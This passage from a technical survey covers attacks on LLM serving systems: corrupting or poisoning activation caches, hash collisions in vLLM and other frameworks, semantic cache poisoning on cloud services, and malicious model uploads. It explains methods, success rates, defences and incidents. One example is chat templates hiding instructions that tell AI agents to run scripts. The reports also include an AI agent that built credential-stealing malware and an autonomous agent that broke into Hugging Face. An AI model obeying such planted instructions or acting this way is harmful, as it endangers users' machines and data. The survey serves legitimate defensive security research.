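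In the simplest version, the proof was 77.61 MB in a test with vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the vectors made up 93% of it. Zhou and colleagues' improved system, VIDA, proves the distances without sending the vectors. It cuts data transfer time by up to 99.2% and makes the whole process up to 6.6 times as fast as earlier methods.

The scheme protects an honest owner from a dishonest host. A compromised owner could sign an index that already lacks the links to the safety notice, and every proof would still be valid. A deployer that doesn't trust the owner can avoid this by building a new graph from vectors it has already checked, though this means indexing the whole collection again.

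## Experiments on cached activations

Passages returned by a search become part of the prompt, and the server turns that prompt into cached activations before the model generates any text. Anyone who can influence the cache can change the answer without changing the visible prompt.

### What the cache holds

For every token, each layer of a language model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. (They are separate from the keys and values of a lookup table, though they play similar parts.) The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, gives each token a weight, and adds up the values in those proportions:

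$$w_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_t=\sum_{j\le t} w_{t,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $j$ is any position up to it, and $d$ is the dimension of a key. If there are only two tokens and their scores (the exponents) are 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. Altering a key changes how much attention its token gets, and altering a value changes what the token contributes.

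A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change when more text follows. Without a cache, the server would have to recompute the keys and values of the 999 earlier tokens to write the thousandth.

### Reusing a cache for another request

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. Prefix reuse takes advantage of this. vLLM has used it by default since version 0.6.0, according to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. It divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and looks up each block by a hash:

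$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{tokens of block } i,\ \text{extras})$$

The extras can include the name of an adapter or a "salt", a label that limits sharing to one group of users. Because each hash includes the previous one, a block matches only if all the text before it matches too, so two prompts that differ in their first word share no blocks.

This rule also stops an ordinary user from planting different keys and values for somebody else to reuse, because the same text from the beginning gives the same keys and values, apart from rounding. This protection depends on the hash function, and some serving software has used weak ones.

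Prefix reuse saves little computation when the shared text changes position. If a search returns the same three documents in a different order, the server must process most of them again. Newer systems, such as CacheBlend and the commercial LMCache built on it, look up each chunk of text by its own tokens and reuse its cache wherever the chunk appears.

Reusing a chunk's cached values is difficult because they also reflect the text before it. Suppose a prompt describes a museum and continues with "It closes at five." In the first layer, the value for "It" usually depends only on the word itself. In later layers, the model has mixed in information from the earlier text, so the cached values for "It" also contain some information about the museum. If the server reuses them for the same sentence in a prompt about a pharmacy, they still partly refer to the museum.

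In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put various texts in front of the same passage and compared its keys and values with those computed with nothing in front. Keys differed by about 50% on average and values by about 25%. Random noise of about 20% was enough to change the model's output. Systems that reuse chunks at any position therefore recompute some of the tokens, usually 10% to 20%, but they still lose some accuracy. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of questions correctly without reuse, 58% with reuse and no recomputation, and 68% with CacheBlend's method.

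### Overwriting the cache

The earliest of these studies assume that the attacker can write directly to the cache. This requires a compromised server, or access to cached data while it is stored on disk or sent between machines.

In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025), Hossain, Saha and colleagues altered cached keys while a model was running, usually in one middle layer, by adding random noise, setting the keys to zero or rotating them. They call this Malicious Token Injection, though it inserts no tokens. On questions from SQuAD, the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. On a test of recognising positive and negative reviews, accuracy fell by more than 23%.

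Other tests in the same study showed little or no damage. Mild alterations did not change how often multi-step agents succeeded, and zeroing keys did not lower the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's next-token predictions. This is partly because changing a key by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves the token's score by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf{q}_t\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which limits how much a small change can shift one layer's attention. The models were GPT-2, Llama 2 and the first Gemma, all of which are now old. Hossain and colleagues also tried three defences, but accuracy was 60% with or without them, so the alterations had done no harm for a defence to repair.

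Random damage gives an attacker little control over the result. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) tried to steer models with a method they call History Swapping. They asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the cache with one that the same model had computed for a text on the life cycle of stars.

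The answer changed topic in 64 of 324 runs. All 64 overwrote every layer, and overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Judging by the list of settings, about a third of the runs overwrote every layer, so about 60% of those succeeded. The result was hard to predict. In one series with Qwen3-8B, replacing 25% of the cache made the model continue about coffee for a while and then drift to stars. Replacing 50% made it repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Replacing 75% switched the topic at once, but the answer still ended with a summary table about espresso, presumably because of information left over from before the swap. All the runs used the same pair of topics, so the 64 successes are weak evidence of how often the method would work on other conversations.

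### One flipped bit

An attacker might also change the cache without software access to it by using Rowhammer, a hardware attack in which a program reads one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. Researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer on graphics cards. Memory with error correction repairs a single flipped bit, but many graphics cards ship with error correction turned off.

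Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in software, without a physical attack, to find out how much damage one flip in a shared block could do. Their test service ran Qwen3-8B, and every request began with the same 103 tokens of instructions, so all requests read the same cached blocks. In each of 2,400 trials, they flipped one bit of one randomly chosen number among the cached values.

The effect depends on which of the number's 16 bits flips. The BF16 format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale), and seven for the remaining digits.

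| Flipped bit | The number 1.0 becomes | Requests whose output changed | Trials with gibberish, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit bit | 1.0078 | 19.8% | 0 |
| First digit bit | 1.5 | 42.7% | 0 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 | 45.0% | 0 |
| Sign | −1.0 | 45.9% | 0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | Almost 0 | 54.2% | 24 |
| Highest exponent bit | Infinity | 91.9% | 127 |

For 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of trials produced gibberish, and the altered output still read normally. In one example, a description of a model atom suggested "Oxygen" as a label where the original had "Helium". Yamamoto and Matsuura call this silent divergence, because nobody would notice it without seeing the original answer. However, they counted any change of wording, including many trivial ones, and did not measure how often an answer became wrong. An attacker who flips a random bit also can't choose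 what the new answer says.

In a separate test, requests that began with different instructions gave exactly the same output as before in all 120 trials. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 24,000 requests through corrupted blocks, in 240 separate runs of 100 requests each, across two models of 8 billion parameters. The share of altered answers did not decline, and the server never removed the damaged block during a run. Because each run had 100 requests, the experiment shows persistence only over that span.

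A real attacker would have to find the block in physical memory and flip a bit there. Nobody has shown this for a shared block. When Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and offered a patch, the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the scenario plausible in current deployments.

### Contaminating a shared cache with ordinary requests

The attack by Zhang and colleagues, published in July 2026, needs no access to the server's memory. The attacker sends a normal request containing a specially prepared passage followed by some widely used text, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The server caches the values for the widely used text, which are affected by the passage before it. When another user's prompt contains the same text, the server fetches the contaminated values, even though that prompt has nothing suspicious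 in it.

The attack works only if users share one cache and the server reuses chunks at any position. In the main experiments, the attacker also had a copy of the same model and used it to prepare the passage. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, with contaminated values making up 30% of the victim's context before recomputation. They report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the share of answers that changed in any way. The attacker's chosen wrong answer appeared in about 90% of cases.

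Less favourable conditions lowered the rate but did not stop the attack. With contaminated values in only 10% of the context, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 53% to 81% of the time, depending on how the server recomputed tokens. After 2,048 tokens of unrelated conversation, it still appeared 46% to 48% of the time. The attacker did much worse without a copy of the target model. Passages prepared on Llama-3.1-8B and used against six other models often changed the answer, but produced the chosen one only 9% to 46% of the time.

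These figures assume that the contaminated chunk is already in the cache. In a busy service, a legitimate request has probably cached a popular text first, so an attacker has no chance to contaminate it. Obscure text is easy to contaminate but rarely reused. Zhang and colleagues think the attack suits moderately popular material, such as shared documents and code files. They tested it only on their own machines, not on a public service, so how often an attacker would get the chance is unknown.

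In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, another group (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) ran the same attack with a limited computing budget on science and programming questions. It succeeded much less often, in 2% to 68% of cases depending on the model and the questions. The task and the budget both differed, so this doesn't refute the original 94% result, but it shows that 94% is not a general rate.

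Zhu and colleagues' own attack, from October 2026, targets systems that save a model's reasoning and reuse it for similar questions. These systems may keep only the text and cache of the last part of the reasoning. In the attack, the discarded first part argues for a wrong answer. The remaining text mentions that answer without the argument, but its cached values still reflect the argument.

The attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time across three models and three question sets when the later question was the one the attacker had prepared for. When the system searched its store for similar earlier reasoning and retrieved three entries, the attack succeeded on 16% to 46% of new questions. To check whether the cache itself mattered, Zhu and colleagues computed the cache from the remaining text, without the discarded part. The attack then succeeded less often with every model and question set.

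Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the chat interface, but they did not run the whole attack through it. They built the store directly from prepared text and tested separately whether a user could get the system to write such text. They also report that a screening program flagged only 1% of the remaining texts. That program looks for planted instructions, so it would be unlikely to catch a wrong answer in plain prose, and the result is weak evidence of how better screening would perform.

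A contaminated cache can also cause harm within a single conversation. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that makes invisible changes to a picture so that the model later recommends a particular share when the user asks for investment advice. Many services drop old images to save space but keep the cache of the conversation that followed. An ordinary attack stopped working once the model could no longer attend to the picture. An attack designed to last still succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with pictures of landmarks, and 40% to 60% with everyday photographs and different products. Preparing the picture requires full access to the model.

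They then kept the conversation text fixed and changed only the cache. The attack succeeded only with the cache that the model had computed with access to the altered picture. The attack could still work after the server replaced the conversation with a summary and kept the summary's cache.

### How much altered content a model tolerates

*KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models*, an undated blog post, reports a result that seems to point the other way. It starts from a fault in SGLang that made the server read cached data from the wrong addresses. A large open model still solved 75% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 85% normally. A follow-up experiment replaced randomly chosen parts of the cache in two Qwen2.5 models and measured accuracy on 100 of these problems.

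| Share of cache replaced | 7B model, values from other prompts | 7B model, zeros | 7B model, random noise | 1.5B model, values from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% | 87% | 66% |
| 2% | 86% | 75% | 2% | 55% |
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 2% | 41% |
| 30% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

The drop from 87% to 81% could be chance with only 100 problems. The larger model clearly tolerates a good deal of foreign material if it resembles what a model normally computes. This is probably because attention gives irrelevant tokens a low weight, whether they come from a long prompt or a corrupted cache. Random noise is unlike anything the model processed in training, and it can attract attention or distort the weighted sum at every later step.

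This is compatible with the successful attacks, because the blog's experiment scattered unrelated values at random, not values chosen to produce a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison. The attacker's answer never appeared when they put random text in front of the shared passage. It appeared 17.5% of the time with a plain instruction to give that answer, 23.5% of the time with ordinary false statements, and every time with the specially prepared passage. Most contamination of a cache is therefore fairly harmless, and an attacker has to do some work to make it harmful. Ganesh and colleagues' failures with a quarter of the layers also support this.

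The studies also use different measures. Yamamoto and Matsuura counted an output as changed if a single word differed, but a model can word a solution differently and still get the sum right. Their flips in the highest exponent bit, which pushed numbers far outside the normal range, are closer to the noise column of the table. There, results from both studies show that a small change can wreck the output.

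This tolerance limits the damage from accidents, but it also makes corruption harder for a deployer to notice. A service with a partly corrupted cache may still answer most questions well, and routine quality tests would show a small dip at most.

### Checking cached blocks

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum. When a block is full, the server computes a SHA-256 hash of its keys and values and stores it with the block. Before each reuse, the server computes the hash again. If the hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the text. The change to vLLM takes about 100 lines of code. In tests, it caught all 120 flipped bits and raised no false alarms in 3,000 undisturbed requests.

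Yamamoto and Matsuura report almost no slowdown from the check, with 13.80 tokens per second with it and 13.69 without. However, they ran one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share the same memory. On an ordinary server, each check has to copy the block from the GPU to the processor's memory. Whether the check is practical there depends a lot on the model. A block of 16 tokens takes about 2.25 MiB in Qwen3-8B, so reusing 10,000 tokens of shared text would mean copying and hashing about 1.4 GiB for every request. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache, so the same text would take about 9 MB.

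The checksum misses changes made after the check but before the GPU reads the block, or in the short time before the server stores the first hash. It also runs only when a request reuses a block, so it would miss an attacker who overwrites the cache of an answer in progress, as Hossain and colleagues and Ganesh and colleagues did. Because the hash uses no secret key, someone who can write to both a block and its stored hash could replace them together.

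VeilKV, from November 2026, addresses that last problem. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, designed it mainly to stop the operators of storage systems from reading users' text. It encrypts each block before storage and attaches an authentication tag, a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the secret key. The tag also covers a description of where the block belongs:

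- the model, the tokenizer and the settings for encoding positions;
- the layer, the block's place in the text, and whether it holds keys or values;
- for text that users may share, all the tokens up to that point;
- for private text, the owner and a number that is valid for one request only.

Each tag also includes the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. History Swapping substitutes a cache that the same model computed for a different text. A check that tested only whether the server had produced a block would accept blocks from this cache, but VeilKV would reject them because they belong to another text and request.

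Yi and colleagues changed the encrypted data, cut blocks short and altered the descriptions, and VeilKV rejected the tampered data in all 493,640 checks before the model used any of it. In vLLM with two small models, VeilKV also gave the same answers as an unprotected cache. However, it adds considerable delay. With Llama-3.1-8B, protecting a cache took a median of 103 milliseconds for the shortest prompts (32 to 63 tokens) and 555 milliseconds for the longest (512 to 767 tokens). Decrypting and checking it took 37 to 494 milliseconds. A scrambling method that runs entirely on the GPU took 32 to 33 milliseconds to protect a cache and 50 to 52 to recover it, but Yi and colleagues broke that method in the same paper.

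VeilKV is still a prototype. It simulates the special hardware that would guard the key, and it relies on storage that no attacker can roll back to an earlier state. It has to decrypt a block before the GPU can use it, so it would not detect a bit flipped in GPU memory afterward.

The table shows what each check would do against the attacks in this section. Only the checksum's detection of flipped bits and VeilKV's detection of altered storage have been tested. The other entries are inferred from how the two designs work.

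| What the attacker does | Checksum | VeilKV |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a stored block | Catches it at the next reuse, unless the attacker replaces the hash too | Catches it |
| Flips a bit in a shared block in GPU memory | Catches it at the next reuse | Misses it |
| Overwrites the cache of an answer in progress | Misses it | Misses it in GPU memory; catches it if the block comes from protected storage |
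| Contaminates a chunk that other users reuse at any position | Misses it | Blocks the reuse, if the server insists on matching the earlier text |
| Gets the system to save reasoning with a misleading part removed | Misses it | Blocks the reuse on the same condition |
| Uses a picture whose influence outlasts its removal | Misses it | Misses it if the server keeps the chain intact and only hides the picture from the model |

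The checksum fails against the last three attacks because the model computed the cached values correctly from the text or image it was given, and the server hashed them correctly. VeilKV can't recognise harmful values either. It helps only by tying a block to the text before it, which stops the server from reusing the block at arbitrary positions and gives up the savings that led people to build systems that allow such reuse.

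### Limiting what a server may reuse

Some changes to how the server reuses activations would add less overhead. A server can limit sharing to one customer's users by giving each customer a separate salt, though the attacker may be one of those users. It can also compute every reusable chunk with no text before it. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack is less applicable to such systems, since the attacker's passage cannot influence the chunk. However, the chunk then lacks the context of the prompt it ends up in, so the server still has to recompute some tokens to keep answers accurate.

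Recomputing more tokens also weakens the attack. With one method, the attacker's answer appeared 73% of the time when the server recomputed 20% of the reused tokens and 11.5% when it recomputed 80%, at 3.5 times the overhead. Recomputing 80% gives up most of the benefit of caching. An attacker who expects recomputation can prepare for it and regain some of the lost success. Two existing defences that delete suspicious entries did worse. After they had removed half the cache, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time.

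For saved reasoning, Zhu and colleagues suggest screening all the text that contributed to a cache, including the parts the system is about to discard. This requires more screening, and it works only if the screen can recognise a misleading argument. Altered pictures are even harder to screen, because they look normal to a person. The reliable remedy is to remove the picture and recompute the cache of everything that followed it. That takes time and memory, and any text the model already wrote under the picture's influence stays in the conversation.

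## Audits of serving software and reports of real incidents

Prefix reuse is safe only if the server never treats two different texts as the same. Most servers identify text by its hash, so an attacker who finds two texts with the same hash can cache one and have the server use it in place of the other. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026) examined this risk in ten frameworks for running language models or building services on them.

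### How ten frameworks recognise cached content

The audit covered three kinds of cache. A prefix cache holds the attention keys and values computed for text. A multimodal cache holds images, audio or video that the server has already prepared for the model. A semantic cache holds finished answers, not activations. When someone asks a question similar to an earlier one, the service sends the stored answer without running the model.

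| Framework | How it recognises cached text | Can different texts share an entry? | Can different pictures share an entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Yes |
| SGLang | Search tree of tokens, no hash | No | Yes |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | – |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | – |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | – |
| TGI (Hugging Face) | xxHash | Yes | – |
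| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | A hash similar to FNV | No | No |
| LangChain, GPTCache, ModelCache | Similarity of meaning (semantic cache) | – | – |

A dash means that the question does not apply or that the paper gives no information. Six of the seven frameworks with a prefix cache used non-cryptographic hashes, which don't stop someone from deliberately finding two inputs with the same hash.

vLLM's picture cache had a different fault. It used BLAKE3, a strong cryptographic hash, but applied it only to the raw pixel data and left out the picture's dimensions and colour palette. Two pictures that looked quite different could therefore have the same hash. SGLang shortened its SHA-256 hashes of pictures, which weakened them, and used the faster xxHash for pictures already in GPU memory.

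### Four rules for a safe cache

A cache that uses hashes files each entry under a key:

$$k = H(S(d, m),\ id)$$

Here $d$ is the content and $m$ its metadata, such as a picture's dimensions. The function $S$ turns both into one string of bytes, a step known as serialisation. The label $id$ identifies the user or group that owns the entry, and $H$ is the hash function. Wu, Ying and colleagues propose four design rules:

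- Sound serialisation: if two inputs produce the same bytes, they must be equivalent. vLLM's picture cache broke this rule.
- Separate namespaces: different users or groups must get different keys, even for the same content.
- Collision-resistant hashing: the chance that different bytes lead to the same key must be negligible.
- Safe retrieval: the cache may return an entry only if the match, whether exact or approximate, satisfies the other rules.

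Semantic caches cannot easily meet the last rule because they are designed to match questions that are not identical. How the rules apply also depends on what counts as the input. HIJACKKV, the attack that contaminates a shared chunk through the text before it, breaks the serialisation rule only if that text counts as part of the input.

### Six weaknesses, each costing under a dollar

Wu, Ying and colleagues attacked vLLM 0.6.4 and GPTCache 0.1.44 on their own computer, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary user who shared a cache with the victim and could send unlimited requests.

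| What the attacker achieves | Cache | Result of the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a service's standing instructions for other users | Prefix | The altered instructions took effect, in a copy of the published instructions for the Grok chatbot | $0.05 |
| Plants an answer that similar questions retrieve | Semantic | 66% of customers' questions retrieved a planted answer, on average | $0.75 |
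| Does the same where the service adds retrieved documents to each question | Semantic | Comparable success with a fifth as many planted questions | $0.15 |
| Makes the model read harmless code in place of harmful code | Prefix | An automated code review missed a malicious package | About $0.05 |
| Hides one part of a text from the model | Prefix | The same review ignored the harmful part | About $0.05 |
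| Gets a banned picture treated as a permitted one | Multimodal | A moderator for a cat lovers' club failed to notice a dog | Almost nothing |

The semantic cache figures come from 100 questions about cancelling a subscription, for which the planted answers promoted a competitor. The hit rate peaked at 72%, though the paper's introduction gives 75%. Requiring closer similarity for a cache match sharply reduced hits on planted answers but also reduced legitimate reuse.

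The code review and picture tests were single demonstrations, so they show that the flaws are real but don't give a success rate. The reported costs cover only the attacker's computing. As with HIJACKKV, the attacker has to act before a legitimate request caches the same text, but several chat platforms include the date in their instructions, so the cache entry changes every day and the attacker gets another chance. The audit could not cover closed services such as those of OpenAI and Google because they don't publish their hash functions.

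### Who fixed what

Six of the projects confirmed the reports: vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy. Three of them had adopted fixes by the time of the paper.

vLLM first added an option to mix a random value into the hash, and later an option to use SHA-256. For pictures, it now converts everything to one colour format and includes the dimensions in the hash. AIBrix also added a random value. GPTCache accepted a patch that lets operators have a language model review each stored answer before the service sends it. In tests, this review cut the average hit rate of planted answers from 66% to 27%, and it typically adds between 0.2 and 3 seconds. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which the audit had not found vulnerable, adopted vLLM's new method of hashing pictures. The paper reports no completed fix for SGLang, rtp-llm or LMDeploy.

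A random value works because it forces the attacker to find a collision by sending requests to the service instead of preparing one in advance. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that this raises the cost of an attack from a few cents to about $88 million. CIRCL's advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), puts the odds of an accidental collision at one in a trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages averaging 300 tokens. SHA-256 takes about ten times as long as vLLM's old function but adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or 1 to 2 milliseconds for a 10,000-token prompt.

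The paper mentions three official vulnerability numbers without giving them, but two public records describe matching flaws in vLLM. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) covers the text cache, advises users to upgrade to version 0.7.2, and explains that a change in Python 3.12 had made the hash more predictable. In that record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none", but its assessment dates from February 2025, the month the flaw became public, so it is little evidence of what happened later. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* covers the picture cache and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria.

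### Caches of finished answers on public clouds

Semantic caches are a standard feature of large cloud services. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, also presented at NDSS in 2026, tested the caches of Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Alibaba. The attacker sends a question that the embedding model scores as similar to a target question but that makes the language model write the answer the attacker wants. The service stores that answer and gives it to the next person who asks something like the target question. A parent asking whether a child can take aspirin might be told that a low dose is safe.

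The attacker needs only a normal account and does not know which embedding model the service uses. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran 500 trials per case, each with a randomly chosen target question and 1,000 other cached questions drawn from public data sets. They kept the services' default settings and had a language model judge whether the reply carried the attacker's meaning. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba, compared with 88% on GPTCache. On GPTCache they also tried 20 rewordings of each of 20 targets, and 95.7% of the rewordings received the planted answer.

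These rates apply to fresh entries, which may not last. By default, Alibaba deletes an entry after 10 seconds and GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries, so an attacker has to keep planting the answer again. The attack also succeeded less often when the cache already held questions very close to the target, or when the required similarity was above 0.95. The researchers attacked commercial clouds under test conditions and report no harm to customers.

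Existing defences inspect each question for signs of manipulation. Wu, Wang and colleagues scored three of them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious questions that are flagged) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. One defence flagged every malicious question, but only 22% of the questions it flagged were malicious, and its average F1 was 0.37. The other two averaged 0.50 and 0.53.

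The paper's own check uses a language model to measure how unlikely the stored answer is as a reply to the new user's question. "Mount Fuji", for example, is an unlikely answer to a question about the world's highest mountain. The check reached an F1 of 0.87 on 100 questions, many of them factual. The paper acknowledges that it would do worse on matters of opinion, because an advertisement for an obscure headset is a natural reply to a question about which headset to buy.

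*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) checks a stored answer against the start of a new one before reusing it. When the cache finds a similar earlier question, a small model drafts the first 20 tokens of an answer to the user's question. The server compares this draft with the opening of the stored answer. If they are similar in meaning, the user gets the stored answer. If they differ, the main model writes a new answer, keeping whatever part of the draft it accepts.

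In tests with 500 samples per attack, planted answers almost never got through, and the cache kept more than 90% of its legitimate reuse. Liang and colleagues also prove that if the comparison mistakes two clearly different texts for a match with probability at most $p_2$, the check catches an attack with probability at least $1-p_2$. With $m$ independent comparisons, this lower bound rises to $1-p_2^m$. If $p_2$ is 5%, one comparison would catch at least 95% of attacks and two would catch at least 99.75%.

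The proof assumes that the planted answer differs substantially from the true one and that the difference shows in the opening. Both assumptions are reasonable when the planted answer refuses to help or recommends a different company. They are less reliable when it starts correctly and gives a wrong dose or a malicious link in its last sentence. Attackers who tried to get around the check gained only a little, but the guarantee does not cover answers that break the assumptions.

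### What attackers have done on model hubs

The audits found exploitable weaknesses, but most publicly reported attacks were simpler, using files that run a program on the victim's computer.

Some model files can carry executable instructions, and many models come with their own loading code. Casey and Santos (2026) studied this practice on five sharing platforms, including Hugging Face and ModelScope. A user who loads such a model runs whatever code its publisher wrote. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, cites a count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

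A malicious upload does not need to contain a working model. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) described a supposed Qwen2 model that consisted of a single 10.2 KB file. Loading the file gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had 108 downloads in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished checking it.

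In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security had found many fake models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

On 24 November, JFrog found an account whose fake Llama model stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the model, tested it on its own machine and published its own secrets in the process. A later upload from the same account had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

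In June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, that for a time let a model's configuration file run code during ordinary loading. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), this happened even when the user had turned off remote code, which should have prevented it. The flaw did not involve the learned weights.

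Attackers can also exploit abandoned account names. If a hub lets someone else register a deleted account's name, software that fetches models by name may download the new owner's files. Pinning the expected hash of each file prevents this. None of the cases here involved a reused account name.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closest to endangering components at their source. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials, spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and reached some internal datasets. The company "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are hosted applications). It makes a stronger claim about its container images and software packages, which it says it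 verified were clean.

### An altered component that did circulate

One incident involved the chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads and so affects what the model writes. Many people run models on their own computers from GGUF files, which hold the template together with the weights.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims is probably lower than the title suggests.

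Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face blocked five models with malicious templates. In one group of models, the template added hidden instructions telling any AI agent with access to the computer to download and run a script. In the other, it made the model begin its replies with a command for the user to run. That command started a remote-control program stored at the end of the model file, in a part that software for running models never reads. The uploader changed the templates after publishing these files, so a deployer who inspected the original upload and then fetched an update would have received the altered version.

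The template is not learned, and the reported attacks did not depend on changing any weights. The scanning tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would not detect a backdoor trained into the same models' weights. When it rebuilds a clean file, it leaves the weights unchanged.

| Reported | What was in the files, or what happened | Was learned content altered? | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
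| March 2026 | A remote-control program posing as Qwen2 | There were no real weights | 108 downloads |
| July 2026 | Intrusion into Hugging Face's internal systems | No evidence of it in public models | Some internal datasets and credentials |
| October 2026 | Cryptocurrency miners posing as models | At least one had no neural network | Described as a mass campaign |
| 24 November 2026 | Programs that steal credentials | The fakes held malicious code; one had no weights | 13 repositories, no known victims |
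| 26 November 2026 | Altered chat templates, some with a hidden program | None reported; the templates changed the models' input | 2,428 downloads |

### Laboratory results beside the public record

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an attacker altering a lookup table, adapter, retrieval index or activation cache in a live system. For each kind of attack, the next table lists the experiments and the furthest the attack is known to have gone. It includes semantic caches and chat templates for comparison.

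| Component | Result in experiments | Furthest known step outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table and its fusion parameters | With the trigger, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complied with 48% to 67% of harmful requests | None reported |
| Adapter | Some backdoors worked on every test prompt | None reported |
| Retrieval index | One planted text per question gave the attacker's answer 88% of the time | None reported |
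| Activation cache | The attacker's answer appeared about 90% of the time in the most favourable tests | Official vulnerability records for vLLM |
| Semantic cache | 88% success on GPTCache | 82% to 89% on three commercial clouds, in researchers' tests |
| Chat template | Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in July 2025 | Five malicious public models in November 2026 |

Tampering with chat templates went from demonstration to attack in about sixteen months, the time between Pillar Security's work and the discovery of the five models. Lookup tables reached production models only in 2026, so by that measure it is too early to expect many reports of tampering with them.

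The entry for retrieval indices depends on what counts as an incident. Anyone who publishes a misleading web page hoping an AI assistant will find it is trying to poison an index, but few people would report that as a security incident. A stranger changing the vectors in a company's database would clearly count.

The lack of reported incidents may be partly because criminals have easier options than backdooring an adapter. A file that steals passwords is useful to an attacker as soon as anyone loads it. A backdoor in an adapter is useful only if the attacker can find out who installed it and get the trigger into that person's requests, or if the planted behaviour, such as recommending a product, benefits the attacker by itself.

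The lack of public reports could also mean that such attacks happened and nobody noticed. If each attack has probability $r$ of leading to a public report, the chance of no reports after $N$ attacks is $(1-r)^N$. For easily noticed attacks with a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of no reports after five attacks is only 3%. If $r$ is 1%, that chance is 60% after 50 attacks, and it takes about 300 attacks to bring it down to 5%. Nobody knows $r$, but the experiments suggest it is low for a careful attacker. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against frequent, crude sabotage but weak evidence against subtle changes.

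Current tools are better at finding malicious programs than malicious weights. Verma and Patel point out that malicious logic in weights does not appear as strings or functions that a scanner could search for. The reports from hubs come from searches for code and hidden text. Some tests screen adapters for backdoors, but nobody has shown that they work reliably on adapters from unknown sources, so a clean scan of a hub would not rule out backdoors.

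Even a victim who suspected tampering might find nothing to examine. A stored answer on Alibaba's service disappears after 10 seconds by default, and DeepSeek keeps part of its activation cache for only minutes. Tables, adapters and indices last longer, but an investigator needs a trusted earlier copy or hash to compare them with. A deployer who kept neither would have only the wrong answers as evidence, and those look much like ordinary language model mistakes.

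## Tests of integrity verification for released files

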